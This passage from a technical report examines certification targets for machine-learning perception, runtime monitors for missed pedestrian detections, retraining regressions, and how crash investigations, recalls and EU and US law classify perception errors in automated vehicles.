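Civil aviation already sets numerical limits for failure conditions. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how an applicant would set one for missed detections. The applicant lists all operating conditions and their expected proportions, uses a fault tree to assign the learned function a permitted probability of failure, and calculates the actual probability over those conditions. According to the paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers this estimate necessary for certification but also expects other evidence of the model's performance.

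EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning does not explain how to derive a requirement on the model from a safety objective. Pai criticised it for not specifying which metrics to use or which values are acceptable, and developed the method for the "No Entry" signs to fill that gap.

European rules are still being prepared. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover AI that assists people or works with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) presented NPA 2025-07 along with a proposed third issue of the concept paper.

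In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says its framework initially restricts how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems. A fixed model is easier to assess because further learning would make an error rate measured before release out of date.

The American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use-case document, which could show applicants how to derive targets in practice, is due in June 2027.

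SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, describes the planned scope of the first issue, which covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. This issue applies up to development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so applicants cannot use it for the most critical functions.

The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but they give no numerical thresholds and no method for calculating them. They also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Since developers expect some wrong answers, "correct" can only mean that the model meets its thresholds. A sign detector that misses 8% of images could then be correct if its requirement allows 10%. Pai counts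 each miss as a model failure, so the same detector can be correct under the draft standard and still have a failure probability of 0.08 in the fault tree.

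## Detecting and correcting perception errors in operation

Even an accurate miss rate can't show whether a car's detector is missing someone at a given moment. Cars already contain many circuits and programs that check for problems during a drive, but engineers designed most of them to find faults, and a detector that misses a person under an umbrella may not be faulty.

### Why hardware checks pass a misclassification

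A hardware check needs a reference to compare with, usually a copy of the same data, a second run of the same computation, or a record of how the system behaved at release.

| Check | What it compares | Result in the umbrella case |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Stored data with extra bits computed from the same data | The bits match |
| Checksum of the weights | The weights in memory with a value recorded at release | The weights are the released ones |
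| Watchdog timer | The time since the program last reported with a limit | The detector reports on time |
| Lockstep processors | Two runs of the same program on the same image | Both runs find no pedestrian |
| Stored test picture | The detector's answer to a known picture with its answer at release | The answers agree |

If radiation had flipped a bit in the weights, one of these checks would probably have detected it. In the umbrella case, the car passes all five checks because it is correctly running the released detector, which misses the pedestrian.

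Checks on the image itself go a little further. In the road-sign system that Hawkins describes, a check before the detector can reject images that are too dark or too noisy, or that show dead pixels, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state. But the camera in the umbrella example delivered sharp images, and a limit strict enough to reject them might also stop the car from driving on any wet evening.

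*TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for lidar detectors, describes missed objects as a silent failure because the planning software receives no sign that anything is missing. Without an alarm, nothing prompts the car to slow down or hand over to the driver. Engineers therefore need checks that compare the detector's output with information that doesn't come from the detector.

### Plausibility rules and confidence scores

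A plausibility rule compares the output with what is physically possible or with the output from a moment earlier. One such rule, the nine-foot limit on pedestrians, removes false positives. Another could raise an alarm when a tracked pedestrian disappears in the middle of an open road. Neither rule helps if the detector never found the pedestrian, because an empty road is also plausible.

Developers can write and verify such rules as ordinary software. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor that checks an AI component against formal specifications, and treats the monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor can then malfunction in the standard's sense, even if the error it is meant to detect is not a malfunction.

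A detector gives each box a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a threshold. Suppose it drew a box around the person under the umbrella but gave it a score of 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. A monitor that also checks discarded boxes could make the car slow down until the next few frames show whether a person is there. This does not work if the detector drew no box, or if it gave a wrong label a high score, for instance by reporting a parasol with a score of 0.95.

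Some monitors use the network's internal values instead. *TRIM* computes simple statistics of these values and tracks them over successive frames, because misses often develop gradually as an object becomes hidden or a sensor degrades. On the public driving dataset nuScenes, it detected failures better than a matched monitor that used single frames. The paper calls the study preliminary and recommends the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, rather than as a standalone safety mechanism.

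The internal values can also look normal while the detector misses someone. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore adds a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. The monitor learns to predict from both models whether the detector has missed a person. The monitor could help in the umbrella example if the foundation model has learned what people under umbrellas look like, but it has nothing else to check against when both models get a scene wrong.

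### Detectors of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm if the current image differs too much from the training images. That difference is only indirectly related to whether the pedestrian detector is wrong about the image.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested such a detector on driving images with added fog and simulated sensor failures. Light fog was hard to detect, but it had little effect on the models that interpreted the images. The detector was better at catching white pixels and random noise when the damage was more severe. In these cases, the changes it missed mostly did little harm.

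That relationship is less likely to hold for the umbrella, which alters only a small part of the image, whereas fog and noise alter all of it. If the training set contains plenty of dusk, rain and umbrellas in separate pictures, an image that combines them may closely resemble the training data. The reverse error is also plausible. A car whose training data included no streets decorated for a festival might detect every pedestrian on such a street and still raise an alarm.

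### A fuzzy-logic monitor for missed cars

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tested whether a monitor can predict a detector's misses from the driving conditions alone. The monitor groups images by weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and learns in which groups the detector tends to fail. It uses fuzzy logic, so an image can belong partly to a group. The method's main attraction is that people can read the resulting rules.

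The experiment used a publicly available detector and images from BDD100k, a collection of ordinary road scenes. The monitor learned ten groups from 6,127 images and rated the detector unreliable in two of them, one typified by a dark city street at night and the other by a city street on an overcast day. The researchers excluded those two groups from the permitted driving conditions, which left 87% of the 2,626 test images. They then compared the fuzzy monitor with three other learned monitors and one that raised alarms at random.

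They scored each monitor on three measures. Safety gain is the share of images in which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share in which it misses one, and availability cost is the share in which it raises a false alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same three measures for a camera system that helps aircraft land, but calculates them separately for dangerous and safe images.

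The table shows each monitor's safety gain divided by the sum of its safety gain and residual hazard, which is the share of dangerous misses the monitor caught.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0% | 3% |

None of these monitors has a much higher figure in the middle column than in the last one, as a useful monitor would. The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses because it raised an alarm for most images of any kind. The fuzzy monitor had few false alarms because it rarely raised an alarm.

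The paper nevertheless concludes that the fuzzy monitor can make the car safer without making it less available. It attributes the lack of safety gain to the restricted driving conditions, which left little for a monitor to improve. This explanation is partly fair, since only about eleven test images contained a dangerous miss, and a monitor that catches none of eleven could still have a true success rate of up to about 24%. But the detector missed at least one object in 41% of the permitted images, and the fuzzy monitor flagged only about 4% of those.

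The comparison between monitors is also rough. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which should be the same for every monitor. For dangerous misses, however, the total ranges from 0.38% to 0.57%, which suggests that the monitors were not all tested on the same images.

A more basic problem is that the detector can find the car in one image and miss it in another taken under the same conditions. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a label for the whole scene can't explain why a camera detects one pedestrian in the rain and misses another. The fuzzy rules are better suited to deciding where a car may drive than to catching individual misses.

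### A second sensor

A system can check its camera against a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and low contrast affect it less. It will catch fewer of the camera's misses if both sensors often fail on the same object.

Cao and colleagues measured this on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same scenes and recorded which objects each one found. The fourth column of the table is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both detectors would miss if their errors were independent.

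| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| All within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The two detectors missed the same object about one and a half times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Distance explains some of this excess, because faraway objects are hard for both to detect. But the excess remains within each distance band and is largest close to the car, where both missed nearly twice as many objects as expected from independent errors. The lidar found only 36% of the pedestrians that the camera missed.

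These miss rates are much higher than a braking system would have in practice, because the dataset includes distant and partly hidden objects that pose no danger, and a detection counted as a miss if its box overlapped the labelled one too little. Cao and colleagues also found that stronger detectors lowered the share of objects that both missed. The results have little bearing on the umbrella, because the analysis did not include weather or lighting.

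A second sensor can still be useful when its detector doesn't recognise the object. Lidar might measure something nearly two metres tall in the road without identifying it as a person, and a car can brake for an unidentified obstacle. A car that does this will also brake more often for steam, spray and blowing plastic bags.

#### Causes that affect both sensors

Some conditions degrade two sensors at once. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar, and safety violations rose significantly. The driving systems in these tests performed better when each sensor lost different information.

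The software also relied more on the lidar than on the camera. When the researchers shifted or tilted the camera, the software could usually correct the error with lidar data. Shifting or tilting the lidar was among the most dangerous disturbances they tested.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* adds that software can corrupt or delay sensor data before the car combines it, for example by repeating an old frame. It also warns that wear or a shift in a sensor's position, together with an outside disturbance, can produce errors that resemble ordinary clutter. The software that combines the data may then treat these errors as real objects.

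Conventional checks can catch some of these problems. In their hands-off driving example, Abbaspour and colleagues require the car to test its calibration every ten minutes. If points in the camera image lie more than two pixels from where they should be, the car must recalibrate or rely on other sensors. This test would detect that a parking bump had knocked the camera out of position, though possibly not until ten minutes later.

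### A second model

Engineers can also run two or more differently trained detectors and look for disagreements. This works only if the detectors make different errors, which is hard to ensure when their developers use similar networks and the same public datasets.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of image classifier on the same 2,000 pictures of everyday objects and compared their errors on 500 others. Two convolutional networks, the type that many camera detectors use, made strongly correlated errors even though one had an extra layer. Their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model, such as decision-tree methods.

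The experiment was small, and Li and colleagues did not tune the models for accuracy, but it suggests that adding a layer does little to make a second model independent. A manufacturer has few very different kinds of model to choose from, because the alternatives in this experiment are poor candidates for finding pedestrians in camera images. Using different training images is more practical, and Salay and colleagues recommended varying both the kind of model and the training images. The models also need to be tested together, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics that treat several detectors as one system.

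*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. If any of the independent perception models reports an object in this zone, a majority of them must confirm it. A serious inconsistency raises an alarm.

With three models, the umbrella case can go three ways:

- If at least two find the pedestrian, the vote confirms the person and the car can brake.
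- If only one does, the vote fails, and the disagreement can raise an alarm.
- If none does, there is no object to vote on and no alarm.

When only one model finds the person, the vote offers some protection if the car slows down in response to the disagreement. If the software instead discards unconfirmed objects, the vote turns a correct detection into a miss.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm must come early enough to act on. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 14 metres while a monitor collects one second of frames. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that developers specify five things for each condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the event. It also notes that monitors can fail because of outdated information, wrong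 thresholds or too many alerts.

False alarms limit how a car can respond to a monitor's warnings. At ten frames a second, the fuzzy monitor's false-alarm rate of 3.2% amounts to one false alarm about every three seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in clusters, because neighbouring frames are similar. A car could ease off the accelerator that often, but it could not brake hard or ask the driver to take over each time.

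### Retraining as repair

When a workshop replaces a cracked camera with another of the same type, the car returns to the design that the manufacturer tested. Retraining a detector instead produces a new function. The new function may find people under umbrellas but miss people the old detector found, a loss that software developers call a regression.

In the test set of 10,000 pedestrians, the old detector missed only the twelve under umbrellas. If the retrained detector finds all twelve but misses eight people crouching beside parked cars, its recall rises from 99.88% to 99.92%. Developers discover the eight new misses only if they compare the two detectors person by person. If the test set contained nobody crouching beside a car, even that comparison wouldn't reveal the new weakness.

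Adjusting a network's weights to recognise pedestrians with umbrellas can change its results for other pedestrians, because the same weights help to recognise all of them. Salay and colleagues explain that training can produce a very different internal structure even when the overall behaviour is similar, and they conclude that developers can't easily reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. They base this on how training works and do not measure how often regressions occur.

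Li and colleagues' experiment offers only indirect evidence. Even when two networks' errors are strongly correlated, one may correctly classify some pictures that the other gets wrong. Engineers want as many of these differences as possible between two detectors that run side by side, but when they retrain a detector, they want every difference to be an improvement.

Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier road tests. If developers drove 6 million kilometres without a dangerous error to meet a validation target, they did so with the old detector. They can run the new one on the recorded sensor data, which is much cheaper than driving the distance again. But the recordings can't show how the car would have moved after a different detection, and someone still has to check what was on the road wherever the two detectors disagree.

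When a detector is retrained or replaced, its monitor may need replacing too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception* points out that monitors based on a network's internal values don't account for retraining, which can change those values. Its own monitor uses conditions outside the network and can continue learning from a new detector's errors, but a threshold that suited the old detector may be wrong for the new one.

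### Field monitoring and redeployment

In ISO's outline of the ISO/PAS 8800 clause on operation, the manufacturer collects field data, evaluates the risk and chooses countermeasures. If it retrains the model, revalidation, re-approval and redeployment follow. It must also re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically, even if the car has caused no known problem.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, a manufacturer's main duties are to define processes for monitoring the AI system, have a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and re-approve any modified AI system before returning it to operation. Even a slightly retrained detector therefore needs a new approval, unlike a replacement camera of the same type, which needs only fitting and calibration.

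According to Betschinske and colleagues, the monitoring required by ISO 21448 includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk at release was accurate. The estimate can be wrong even when the cars have not changed, for example because the fleet meets far more pedestrians with large umbrellas than the manufacturer assumed.

Collecting the right data is difficult because a car doesn't record a missed detection unless something reveals it. Disagreement between sensors or sudden braking by the driver can indicate a miss, and so can later detections. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at five metres, software can search the earlier frames for the same person and save those frames for review. In *Taming Silent Failures*, the monitor logs each violation so that developers can use it to improve the model or the specification.

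Retraining is rarely the fastest countermeasure. While developers collect umbrella pictures, the manufacturer could lower the car's maximum speed at dusk in the rain. This doesn't change the detector, so it can't cause a regression in it, but the manufacturer would still have to test how the car behaves at the lower speed.

Manufacturers may not yet follow this process closely. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve specialists, two thirds of them in Sweden, for their Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations largely lacked formal procedures for following it. The interviewees also said that testing multiplies when a manufacturer sells many hardware variants.

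Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld note that correcting a model can require new data, retraining and another round of verification, which takes far more time than rewriting code. They recommend offering fewer variants and testing each one more thoroughly. They also developed aids to help companies apply ISO/PAS 8800, and six specialists evaluated these aids. The aids cover planning, the assurance argument, requirements, data and testing, but not the clause on operation.

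## How crash investigations, recalls and liability law classify perception errors

Crash investigators, regulators and courts also have to decide what went wrong when a car fails to recognise someone, and they use their own terms. The public records of two crashes are detailed enough to test the engineering categories against: random hardware fault, systematic fault, insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency.

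### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the system's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Its timeline is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

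| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
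| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to its label. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, so it usually treated Herzberg as stationary. If a label lasted long enough for the system to record a second position, it treated her as travelling along the lane, although she was walking across it.

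The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

The system could have prevented the crash if it had made an accurate prediction slightly earlier. It could brake at up to 7 m/s², with the deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at about 72 km/h needs roughly 42 metres to stop, and this car was still about 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact.

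#### Sorting the steps

| Step | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The label keeps changing | Performance insufficiency | The classes may not have covered a person pushing a bicycle |
| A new label erases the tracking history | Insufficiency of specification | It could equally be a systematic fault |
| Pedestrians away from crossings have no goal | Insufficiency of specification | The rule may not have affected this crash |
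| The system delays braking for a second | Insufficiency of specification | Uber chose the delay deliberately |
| Uber's system switches off Volvo's emergency braking | Insufficiency of specification | Uber and Volvo both knew of it and had reasons for it |

The record contains no evidence of a random hardware fault. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier. The lack of a reported failure is only weak evidence that the hardware was working, but the radar and the lidar also both detected an object where Herzberg was.

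The changing labels look like a performance insufficiency, but it isn't obvious which label was right. The system had classes for vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and unknown objects, and Herzberg was a pedestrian with a bicycle. If Uber's labelling instructions didn't cover this case, the specification had a gap. The situation was not unusual, and Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

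The erased tracking history is the hardest step to classify. If Uber required the system to predict the path of every tracked object, the rule that erased an object's history when its label changed violated that requirement and was a systematic fault. If the rule was the requirement, the software met it and the specification was insufficient. The case for a systematic fault is stronger here than in the umbrella example, because a reviewer could have read the rule and foreseen its effect. Uber later changed the system to keep the history when a label changes.

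The NTSB explains the third step somewhat inconsistently. It says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. But it also says that the system could predict a crossing between intersections from a person's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The system never classified Herzberg as one, so the missing goal for pedestrians may have had no effect. The missing goal would be a cause of the crash only if her location also influenced how the system classified her.

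Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. This precaution against the perception system's false positives made a late detection more dangerous. Even after the delay, the system was designed to brake fully only if that would avoid the collision, not if it would only reduce the speed of impact. On the narrow reading of "design intent", the car did not malfunction at this step, because it did what its designers had specified and accepted.

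Volvo's emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's system was controlling the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo modeled the sensors as ideal, so these results are probably a best case.

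#### The NTSB's own conclusion

The NTSB used none of these categories. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators among the contributing causes. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's functional limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The agency could therefore criticise Uber for a perception error without deciding whether the system had a fault.

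According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That suggests a design change could eliminate the cause, as ISO 26262's definition of a systematic failure requires. But Uber had made extensive changes, and one successful replay doesn't show which of them mattered or how the new software would handle other people.

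### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off and dragged her about six metres. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the causes for Cruise, which filed a redacted version of the review with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

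Exponent traced the second movement to a misreading of the first impact. The collision detector uses an object's tracked position just before contact to determine where it hit the car. The relevant lidar sensors could then detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already there, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the system did not classify the position as a stopping place. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

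| Step | Best fit | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not consider that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian | Insufficiency of specification | Developers cannot specify every collision between other road users |
| It reads a frontal impact as a side impact | Performance insufficiency | The design relied on tracking where the sensors see poorly |
| The map mislabels the lane's edge | Systematic fault | The cause of the wrong label is not public |
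| The car pulls over without establishing where the pedestrian is | Insufficiency of specification | Cruise wanted its cars to clear the traffic lane |
| The system does not recognise the legs visible to a side camera | Performance insufficiency | It may have had no requirement to look for people under the car |

Exponent reviewed the car's 19 work orders and identified no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash. The car had issued a recalibration request for a camera that morning, and technicians had cleaned the sensor and confirmed that the problem was gone. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the absence of such failures is a reason to account for functional insufficiencies as well as implementation defects.

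That is true of the misread impact but not of the lane edge. A person or program entered a wrong value in a map, which is as close to an ordinary systematic fault as anything in either crash. A finding of "no hardware or software faults" can leave it out because a map is neither hardware nor software. Waymo, another operator of driverless taxis, has recalled map data together with software in 672 vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024).

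The two crashes also differ in how much the labels mattered. Cruise's system had trouble classifying the pedestrian in the last two seconds, but Exponent found that this didn't affect what the car did after the impact, because the system treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The system's error about her position mattered instead. In Tempe, an unstable label was far more dangerous because the tracking depended on it. An analyst therefore can't rate a labelling error without knowing how the rest of the system uses the label.

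A malfunction monitor eventually stopped the Cruise car. The pedestrian trapped underneath impeded its movement, and one rear wheel no longer turned in step with the others. The car then entered a degraded state, which Cruise defined as the presence of one or more "latched failures". It had responded to a person as it would to a mechanical problem. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres if the monitor had not stopped it.

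#### Which standard of performance?

The first impact is harder to classify. The car would have had to start braking when the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, to avoid her. It sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts the car's acceleration towards the pedestrian while she was still in its lane, because the software confidently predicted that she would be gone in time. It then excuses the late braking by comparing the car with a human driver. The choice of standard affects the classification, because a performance insufficiency is a shortfall relative to some standard. The late braking may not be an insufficiency compared with a human driver's performance, but it clearly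 is one compared with what the car's brakes and computers could have achieved.

### Defects in US vehicle-safety law

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles. *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says the recall addressed a defect in the driving software. Exponent's review, finished a month after the recall, reported no contributing software fault. Both statements can be true because "defect" in US law is a much broader term than "fault" in engineering.

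Under the federal vehicle-safety statute (49 U.S.C. 30102), a defect includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". Because performance is listed separately, a recall doesn't require a broken part or a coding mistake. In a 1975 case about truck wheels made by General Motors, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from a component's performance record, without identifying the engineering or manufacturing failure behind it.

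The defect must also relate to safety, which the statute defines in terms of unreasonable risk, so missing a single pedestrian doesn't automatically make a detector defective. This test is closer to the acceptable-risk approach of ISO 21448 than to the fault-based approach of ISO 26262, although a manufacturer's own acceptance criterion doesn't bind the regulator.

Once a manufacturer has notified NHTSA of a safety defect, it may not sell the affected vehicles or equipment until it has remedied them. For a company that owns its whole fleet, the remedy is usually a software update.

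The Cruise recall covered only the car's behaviour after a collision. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and it examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between cars and pedestrians. Five had ended in a collision, and in each of those the car had tried to avoid the person. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, noting that Cruise had ceased operations, and did not rule on whether the cars were cautious enough.

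#### Gates and chains

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns driverless cars that ran into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused an injury. The report attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo [automated driving system] responded to the detection". The field for the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported".

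An engineer could not classify the error from this description. It was a performance insufficiency if the system missed a thin chain, but a specification insufficiency if the system detected the chain and had no suitable rule for responding. This distinction does not exist in the law, and Waymo recalled the software of all 1,212 vehicles.

Waymo states that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. In a recall for bad welds, that figure might be 2%, because only some of the cars were built with a bad weld. Every copy of the software has the same weakness, as with a systematic fault, even if most of the cars never encounter a chain.

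Waymo finished updating its whole fleet in December 2024, before it filed the recall report in May 2025. It stated that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which is a more modest result than replacing a cracked part. A recall can therefore make errors rarer without eliminating them, much as treating a functional insufficiency does.

#### Construction zones on freeways

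In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones on six occasions. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July for 3,871 vehicles, describes the system as giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", but leaves the cause blank.

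The remedy addressed both possible causes. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they might be in one, and let remote staff assist them more. Slowing down helps even if the system is unsure what it sees, so Waymo could reduce the risk without determining which cause was responsible in each case.

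In November 2026, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, along with one over police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. They came days after California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in closed lanes and was still developing the remedy. The new closed-lane recall may mean that the earlier update was not enough, but new routes or conditions could also have exposed a different weakness.

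It is also unclear whether an earlier repair worked. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo had updated its fleet by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update. A regulator may need months of driving data to judge such a repair.

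Some recalls of driving software don't involve perception errors. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slow down but may not stop when they detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The detection was correct but the response was inadequate, so the problem is probably an insufficiency of specification, though it is still a defect under US law.

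#### Tesla in poor visibility

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which needs a driver's supervision. It opened the inquiry in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility, and raised it to an engineering analysis in 2026. The analysis focuses on whether the system detects when its own perception has deteriorated and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

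Under ISO 21448, sensors that perform poorly in reduced visibility have a performance insufficiency, and the reduced visibility is the triggering condition. A system that doesn't detect the problem has a further insufficiency in its monitoring. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) refers to a "potential failure to detect and alert the driver". Under ISO 26262 a failure must result from a fault, but the agency uses the word in its everyday sense, for something the system should have done and did not.

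### European law

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a provider can't avoid reporting a death by arguing that the system worked as designed.

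The definition is also narrower because it depends on harm. If a detector misses a person who jumps out of the way unhurt, the miss is not a serious incident, although it reveals the same weakness as a fatal one. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer would analyse both.

The Act also has little direct effect on cars. It leaves vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules mostly to those rules, so its duty to report serious incidents doesn't apply to them directly. The definition matters more as an example of how legislators can cover perception errors without deciding whether they are malfunctions.

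The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to cars. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

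Suppose the car in the umbrella case is a new model sold in 2027. The court would ask what safety the public is entitled to expect of its emergency braking. The public is not entitled to expect a system that detects everyone. But under the directive, courts must consider any failure of a product to prevent damage if that is its purpose. Emergency braking has that purpose, and the pedestrian's lawyer would certainly argue this.

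The manufacturer could answer that its detector was as good as any on the market and that the manual warned of poor light. The warning might help against a claim by the driver, but the pedestrian never saw the manual. The manufacturer could also point out that a better detector released later does not by itself make the older one defective. Its ISO 21448 documents would be useful evidence of careful development, but its own acceptance criterion would not determine how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

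The word "malfunction" reappears in the rules on proof, which require a court to presume that a product was defective if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. A car that drives into a clearly visible pedestrian might qualify. The manufacturer could argue from ISO 26262's definition that the detector was working and had merely reached its limits. Courts are not bound by an engineering standard's definitions, but until they have decided such cases, the dispute over what counts as a malfunction could affect who wins.

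Even without that presumption, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either of these presumptions. Both rules are useful in cases involving neural networks, because an outsider can rarely explain why a detector missed someone.

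### The accountability objection

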